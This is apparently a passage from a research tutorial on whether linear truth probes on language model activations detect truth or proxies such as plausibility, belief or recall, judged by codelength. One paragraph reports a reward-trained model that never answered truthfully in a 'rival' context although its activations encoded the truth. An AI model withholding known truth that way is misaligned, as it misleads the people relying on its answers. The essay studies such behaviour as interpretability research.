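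| Probe | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes had very similar accuracy on the translation statements, so accuracy couldn't have predicted the large differences in the smaller model. The differences were smaller in the 70B model.

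Codelength might have wrongly ranked the logistic regression direction above the mass-mean direction in its effect on the model. The tilt that helps logistic regression predict labels from the same dataset should also shorten its code for them, yet shifting activations along the untilted mass-mean direction had more effect on the 13B model. The direction with the shortest code is the best one for reading truth from activations, but shifting activations along it need not have the largest effect.

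Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it raised the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. Under this rule, the logistic shift is never longer than the mass-mean shift, and it is only half as long if the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Repeating the experiment with shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage is due to direction.

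Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between decoding and causal effect. Shifting activations along directions specific to one type of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while shifting them along the general truth direction slightly lowered performance. They suggest the model may encode the general direction without using it to produce truthful answers. Training the probe on all types together may instead add several specific directions into one that is useful mainly to the probe.

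Two recent papers report accurate probes whose directions had no causal effect, though neither result is decisive. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but its direction gave no control over the falsehoods the model produced. Part of the analysis rests on only 29 errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a reward-trained model that never answered truthfully in a "rival" context. A linear map recovered the truth perfectly from the model's activations, but shifting the activations never produced a truthful answer in 1,000 episodes per condition. Since the rate of truthful answers was already zero, the experiment could detect only an increase.

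In the second case, a code for the truth labels would probably be very short, so a short code doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The model can also use a direction when the code is long, because its later layers can have large weights along a direction with little variance, whatever prior Alice and Bob chose for the probe.

A causal effect also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark trained another mass-mean probe on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely final words, without any truth labels. Shifting activations along its direction scored 0.70 for making LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, more than twice the score of logistic regression on the city data. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements, which makes this result less surprising. The shift may have changed the model's estimate of how plausible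 a statement was, and this may have changed its answer.

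## Whether it is truth that compresses, or a proxy

Anything in the activations that predicts the truth labels shortens their code, whether or not it is truth. Suppose the activations encode only a proxy, such as plausibility, that agrees with truth on 90% of 1,024 statements. With a calibrated probe that reads this proxy, each label takes 0.469 bits on average, so the message takes about 480 bits, plus the bits needed to learn the probe. The labels are compressed by a factor of up to 2.13, even though the activations don't represent truth. Shuffled-label controls wouldn't reveal the problem, because the relation between the proxy and the labels is real. With 95% agreement, the labels would take 293 bits, slightly fewer than the 296 bits of the invented online code.

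The proxy can have a shorter code than truth when the dataset is small. In the learning-curve example, sending 512 labels with the slow probe took 345 bits, and sending 1,024 took 447. Suppose that probe was finding truth and the 90% proxy is easy to find. The proxy would take about 240 bits for 512 labels and 480 for 1,024, so truth would have the shorter code only in the larger dataset. Marty and colleagues use the same kind of trade-off to predict which features a learner will rely on at each dataset size. On partly synthetic datasets, their theory accurately predicted how learners behaved when the test data differed from the training data.

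A measure computed from the labels can distinguish truth from the proxy only by using statements on which the two disagree. If they agree on every statement, their labels are identical.

### Measuring how easy the proxy is to learn

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict which of two features a model would adopt. The *target* feature always determines the label. The *spurious* feature usually occurs with the target in the training data, but sometimes without it. They computed an online codelength for each feature and divided the spurious feature's by the target's. A high ratio means the target is relatively easy to learn.

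The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the codes for the two features were about equally long (0.36 and 0.29 kilobits). The classifier then made no errors, even when only 0.1% of its training examples contained the spurious feature alone. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its code took 398 kilobits, and the classifier failed even when many training examples contained the spurious feature alone.

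The uniform code for those 200,000 examples would take only 200 kilobits. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting by classifiers trained on the early blocks, which is again the problem of overconfident early probes. The figures can therefore rank the features, but they are poor estimates of how many bits the harder ones need.

The pattern held for language models fine-tuned on 20 sets of generated sentences, where the target was grammaticality and the spurious features included sentence length and particular words. The easier the target was to learn relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to perform almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was the easier feature, the models used it even without counterexamples in the training data.

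This suggests a simple check for truth probes: encoding the proxy's labels as well. If the plausibility labels take 60 bits to send and the truth labels take 300, a probe trained on data where the two mostly agree will probably learn plausibility first. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used linear probes and online codelength in this way to measure how easily a probe can extract unwanted cues, such as negation words, from a model.

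The check is limited because Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network when they computed codelengths, whereas a truth probe works on frozen activations. They also say they haven't established that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. The ratios can be noisy too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) repeated the measurement with five random seeds per feature pair, and one ratio was 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.42.

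### Plausible text

Plausibility is the obvious proxy for truth, since language models learn by predicting text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

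The sign changes because "The city of Paris is not in" makes the model expect "France", which would complete a false statement.

A correlation of 0.85 between log probability and truth is enough for a very short code. If log probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements, a probe that used only log probability would classify about 95% of the city statements correctly and need about 0.19 bits per label. That is roughly 200 bits for 1,024 labels, not counting the bits needed to learn the probe. A short code for the city statements alone is therefore no evidence that a probe detects truth instead of plausibility.

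Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation with their probes trained on nonfactual text, in which the last token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely one. These probes labelled the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on the city statements and their negations did much better across the datasets, so they can't rely on plausibility alone. They may still combine it with other features, and training a probe only on affirmative statements does not discourage it from using plausibility.

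### Common belief

Nearly everyone who knows about Paris believes that it is in France, so a direction for "people believe this" would classify the city statements as accurately as a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation and cite a point by Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers who examined earlier truth probes, that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

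Separating truth from belief requires false statements that many people accept and true ones that many people reject. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, can mislead, since the probe that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on it scored close to chance on other datasets. In a set made up entirely of misconceptions, truth is negatively correlated with belief, so a probe could succeed by learning that popular answers are wrong.

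Even with a perfect set of statements, the labels may not match what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers take labels from maps and reference works, while the model may never have encountered a given city. If the activations track what the model learned, its mistakes and gaps lengthen the code for the researcher's labels. A long code could then reflect the model's ignorance, even if the activations clearly represent its own assessment of each statement.

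### Recall of a fact

When the statements are the model's own answers, a probe might detect whether an answer draws on something the model learned about the subject, not whether it is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. When a model makes up a birthplace for an obscure person, it has no such association to draw on.

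Cheang and colleagues sorted 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B. They blocked the attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

| Type of answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 |
| Wrong, associated with the subject | 1,406 |
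| Wrong, unassociated | 7,381 |

Existing detection methods separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

These counts give a real example like the 480-bit one. If a probe detected the unassociated errors perfectly and detected nothing else, its prediction of whether the model recalled something would match whether the answer is correct 88.6% of the time. The correctness labels would then take 0.35 bits each, compared with 0.86 for a code that uses only the fact that 29% of the answers are correct. Most of the apparent truth signal in this dataset could therefore come from recall.

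The categories are somewhat uneven because correct answers didn't have to pass the attention test, and some must fall below the threshold, which was set at their own average. The sorting rule also partly explains why correct answers and associated errors have similar attention patterns, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. But they found the same similarity when they altered the activations over the subject and over the last token, which the sorting rule didn't use.

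The mix of errors depends on the questions. Associated errors made up 1% of the answers about the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 14% of those about the most popular. A dataset about obscure people would therefore make a recall probe look like an excellent truth probe. Encoding the labels for only the correct answers and the associated errors, in equal numbers, would remove most of the recall probe's advantage.

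### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote thousands of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings that are neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. They tested truth probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained to separate true from false frequently labelled the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even after a calibration step that let them abstain. The probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that these probes find proxy directions that only partly reflect truth.

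High confidence on invented names is weaker evidence than poor transfer that a probe tracks a proxy instead of truth. A probe trained only on true and false statements has no examples showing where its direction stops being meaningful, so it could track truth for real cities and still give arbitrary answers for fictitious ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe has a third class for invented statements and generalised better. But encoding three labels creates a new proxy, which is whether the names are familiar. Their city data has 2,768 true, 2,732 false and 1,752 invented statements. A probe that only recognised unfamiliar names would need no bits for the invented statements and one bit for each of the others, or 0.76 bits per label on average. The uniform code for three labels takes 1.58 bits, so the labels would compress by a factor of 2.1 even though the probe could not tell true from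 false. Alice can avoid this by first sending which statements are invented and then encoding "true" or "false" for the rest, because only the compression of the second part bears on truth.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tried to separate unfamiliarity from the lack of a truth value. They added statements about well-known fictional places and things, such as Bikini Bottom, which models have probably read about. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from everything else, then moved one group of statements into the "true" class and retrained the probe. Moving the invented statements changed up to 40% of the probe's classifications, while moving the fictional ones changed at most 8.2%.

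Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on familiarity than on linguistic form, but the groups also differ in size. The largest change occurred for word definitions, where the 3,500 invented statements outnumbered the 2,469 true ones and so made up most of the new "true" class. The city data had two and a half times as many invented statements as fictional ones. Repeating the test with groups of equal size would show how much of the difference is due to familiarity.

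### Making truth and the proxy disagree

The most direct remedy is to build a dataset in which the proxy doesn't help. For plausibility, the steps are:

1. Score every candidate statement for plausibility with a model's log probabilities, and divide the scores into high and low.
2. Collect equal numbers of statements that are plausible and true, plausible and false, implausible and true, and implausible and false. For 1,024 statements, each group has 256.
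3. Shuffle the statements and encode the truth labels as usual.

The proxy now agrees with truth half the time, so it saves no bits on its own. Partial balancing helps less than one might expect, because a proxy that agrees with truth 75% of the time still shortens the code from 1,024 bits to 831.

Implausible true statements are the hardest group to write, but negation makes them easy to produce. Adding "not" to the city statements reverses the correlation between plausibility and truth, but it also introduces the polarity-sensitive direction discussed in the previous section. Lovering and colleagues also had too few sentences with the target feature alone, so they held the spurious feature constant, comparing sentences that had both features with sentences that had only the spurious one. On their number sequences, both methods gave similar codelengths. The equivalent for truth is to use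 only plausible statements, half of them true.

If the dataset already exists, the researcher can at least report the bits separately for the statements on which truth and the proxy disagree. In the 480-bit example, these exceptions are 10% of the statements, but at 3.32 bits each they account for 340 of the 480 bits. A probe that reads truth should find them no harder than the other statements. If they average more than one bit each, the probe does worse on them than guessing would, which suggests that it reads the proxy.

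Balancing the training data can make a probe more accurate without making its direction more effective at changing the model's output. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones, the probes became more accurate on the Spanish translations. For LLaMA-2-13B, however, the false-to-true effect of shifting activations along the mass-mean direction fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

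### Encoding a new domain with an old probe

A probe trained elsewhere can't learn the new dataset's own shortcuts. This suggests a *transfer codelength*:

1. Train a probe on one domain, such as cities, and give it to Bob.
2. Choose a second domain in which the suspected proxy has a different relation to truth.
3. Send all the second domain's labels with the unchanged probe, and add up the bits.
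4. Compare the total with the uniform code and with an online code trained from scratch on the second domain.

Suppose the first probe has learned a proxy that agrees with truth 90% of the time on cities but only 20% of the time in the new domain. If the probe still predicts with 90% confidence, the labels take 2.69 bits each on average, far more than the 1 bit each takes under the uniform code. With a truth direction that carries over unchanged, Alice could send the labels in few bits from the first statement, without the extra bits that the online code needs while a probe is learning.

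The choice in step 2 matters more than how different the topics look. Cities and Spanish words have little in common, but truth has a strong positive correlation with log probability in both, so a plausibility probe would transfer between them very well. The negated statements are a stricter test of whether a probe tracks truth.

Activations in a new domain may have a different mean or scale, which would make a good direction look bad. Bob can correct the mean without any labels, and he can refit the scale and threshold from the labels he has already received. Refitting the scale and threshold adds about 10 bits for 1,024 labels, by the classical estimate. The scale has to stay positive, because a negative scale would turn the failed proxy above into a predictor that is right 80% of the time, and the labels would take only 0.72 bits each.

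### Counting the bits beyond a proxy

Some proxies are impossible to balance away, but the researcher can give the proxy to Bob for free and count what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this for accuracy and usable information. They train one probe on a baseline $B$ and another on the baseline and the representation $\phi(X)$ together, and subtract:

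$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

The zeros replace the representation so that both probes' inputs have the same length. The usual method trains the second probe on the representation alone, which penalises the representation for lacking anything the baseline contains. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only where the word alone leaves it ambiguous. Probed alone, this representation would score below the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

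Ordinary subtraction and conditional probing can lead to different conclusions about layers. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, layer 1 beat layer 2 on parts of speech by 0.04 bits under subtraction (0.20 to 0.16), but by only 0.02 bits under conditional probing (0.22 to 0.20). In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers, but the information not available from the word vectors lasted much deeper into the network.

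Hewitt and colleagues note that their method would work with description length too. For truth labels, the quantity is

$$\Delta L = L^{\text{online}}(y\mid b)-L^{\text{online}}(y\mid b,x),$$

where $b$ is the proxy's value for each statement. Alice sends the labels twice in the same order and blocks, once with a probe on $b$ alone and once with a probe on $b$ and the activations. If the proxy takes 490 bits, including learning, and the combination takes 330, the activations save 160 bits beyond the proxy. The weight on $b$ needs a much weaker penalty than the weights on the activations. Otherwise the combined probe may rebuild the proxy from thousands of activation entries, and the comparison will depend on the penalty.

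$\Delta L$ may be small because the activations contain little besides the proxy, or because the combined probe had too few labels to learn what they contain. A running total at each block boundary helps to tell these apart, since in the second case the combined probe's total should be improving relative to the proxy's by the last blocks.

The baseline can also be everything visible in the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a baseline that combined the answer, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They then added a single score from a logistic probe on the activations. The tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues and answering multiple-choice questions. Li, Ma and Wang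 measured error detection by AUROC.

| Model and task | Outputs only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Performance with the activations is highest on the recall task, where they add the least to the baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that strong performance alone doesn't establish how much activations add, and the table supports this. But the recall baseline is close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little room for a gain. The four gains are 14%, 14%, 16% and 24% of the remaining distance to 1, so the activations' contribution varies much less than the raw gains suggest. Codelengths would help here, because a probe can keep saving bits on labels it already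 ranks correctly.

The gain depends on how good the baseline is. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, and adding the full response to the baseline cut Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Leaving out the generation signals raised the gains but made the combined detectors worse. The recall labels measure truth only loosely, because an answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. An existing identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct, and for Qwen the identifier alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.983.

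Conditioning on the model's output can remove truth along with the proxies. If the model reliably answers "false" to false statements when asked, its answer already contains the label, and the activations add no further information about it. $\Delta L$ would then be near zero even if the activations encoded truth along a perfect linear direction. $\Delta L$ with this baseline is useful for deciding whether a probe is worth running, but a test of what the activations represent should use a baseline that contains only proxies.

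### Compressing labels and compressing text

Training a language model also shortens a code, but the training loss is the number of bits needed to send the training text, not the truth labels. One might hope the two codes are linked. True statements fit together, so a model could compress them with a few general rules, whereas it would have to memorise unrelated errors one by one. Compressing text would then favour truth over falsehood.

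Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one condition the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He measured

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

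where the sum covers every false solution that his error generator could produce. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%.

With random errors, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. With a consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth, giving the correct solution a share between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being shorter.

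The more common measure is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one false solution. It gave 87.4% for random errors in the 86-million-parameter model, but it is misleading. If half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each false one 5%, so it wins every comparison without any bias toward the correct solution. Krestnikov originally treated a rise in this measure, from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two, as central evidence for compression. But the correct solution's share hardly moved (47.9% to 47.8%), and he withdrew the argument.

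He then tried to vary description length directly. A false rule added a constant from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the product of two numbers. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so if compression drives the preference for correct solutions, the share should rise with table length. These are the results for the 86-million-parameter model.

| Entries in the table | Share against the false answer in the training data (%) | Share against all the rule's possible answers (%) |
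|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 51.9 |
| 16 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 71.8 | 51.3 |

The middle column shows the expected rise, but the last column doesn't. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many false answers, so the false answer in the training data gets less. Krestnikov concludes that compression still motivates his experiments but is not a mechanism they have measured. The first row is also an exception to his main finding, because a single consistent rule lost to the correct answer there. He has no measured explanation for this.

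In another test, he kept the same set of possible false answers but changed how he chose among them for the training data. When the choice followed a rule that larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) could learn, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the chosen false one. Widespread misconceptions are more like these learnable errors than random ones, so the training objective does little to stop a model from encoding common belief where a researcher hopes to find truth.

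Krestnikov measured output probabilities and trained no probes, so the codelength of "correct" and "incorrect" in his models is unknown. It could be short even where the share is 50%. A model trained on two consistent systems of arithmetic has to track which system a solution follows to predict the next step, and a probe could read the labels from that even if the model favours neither system.
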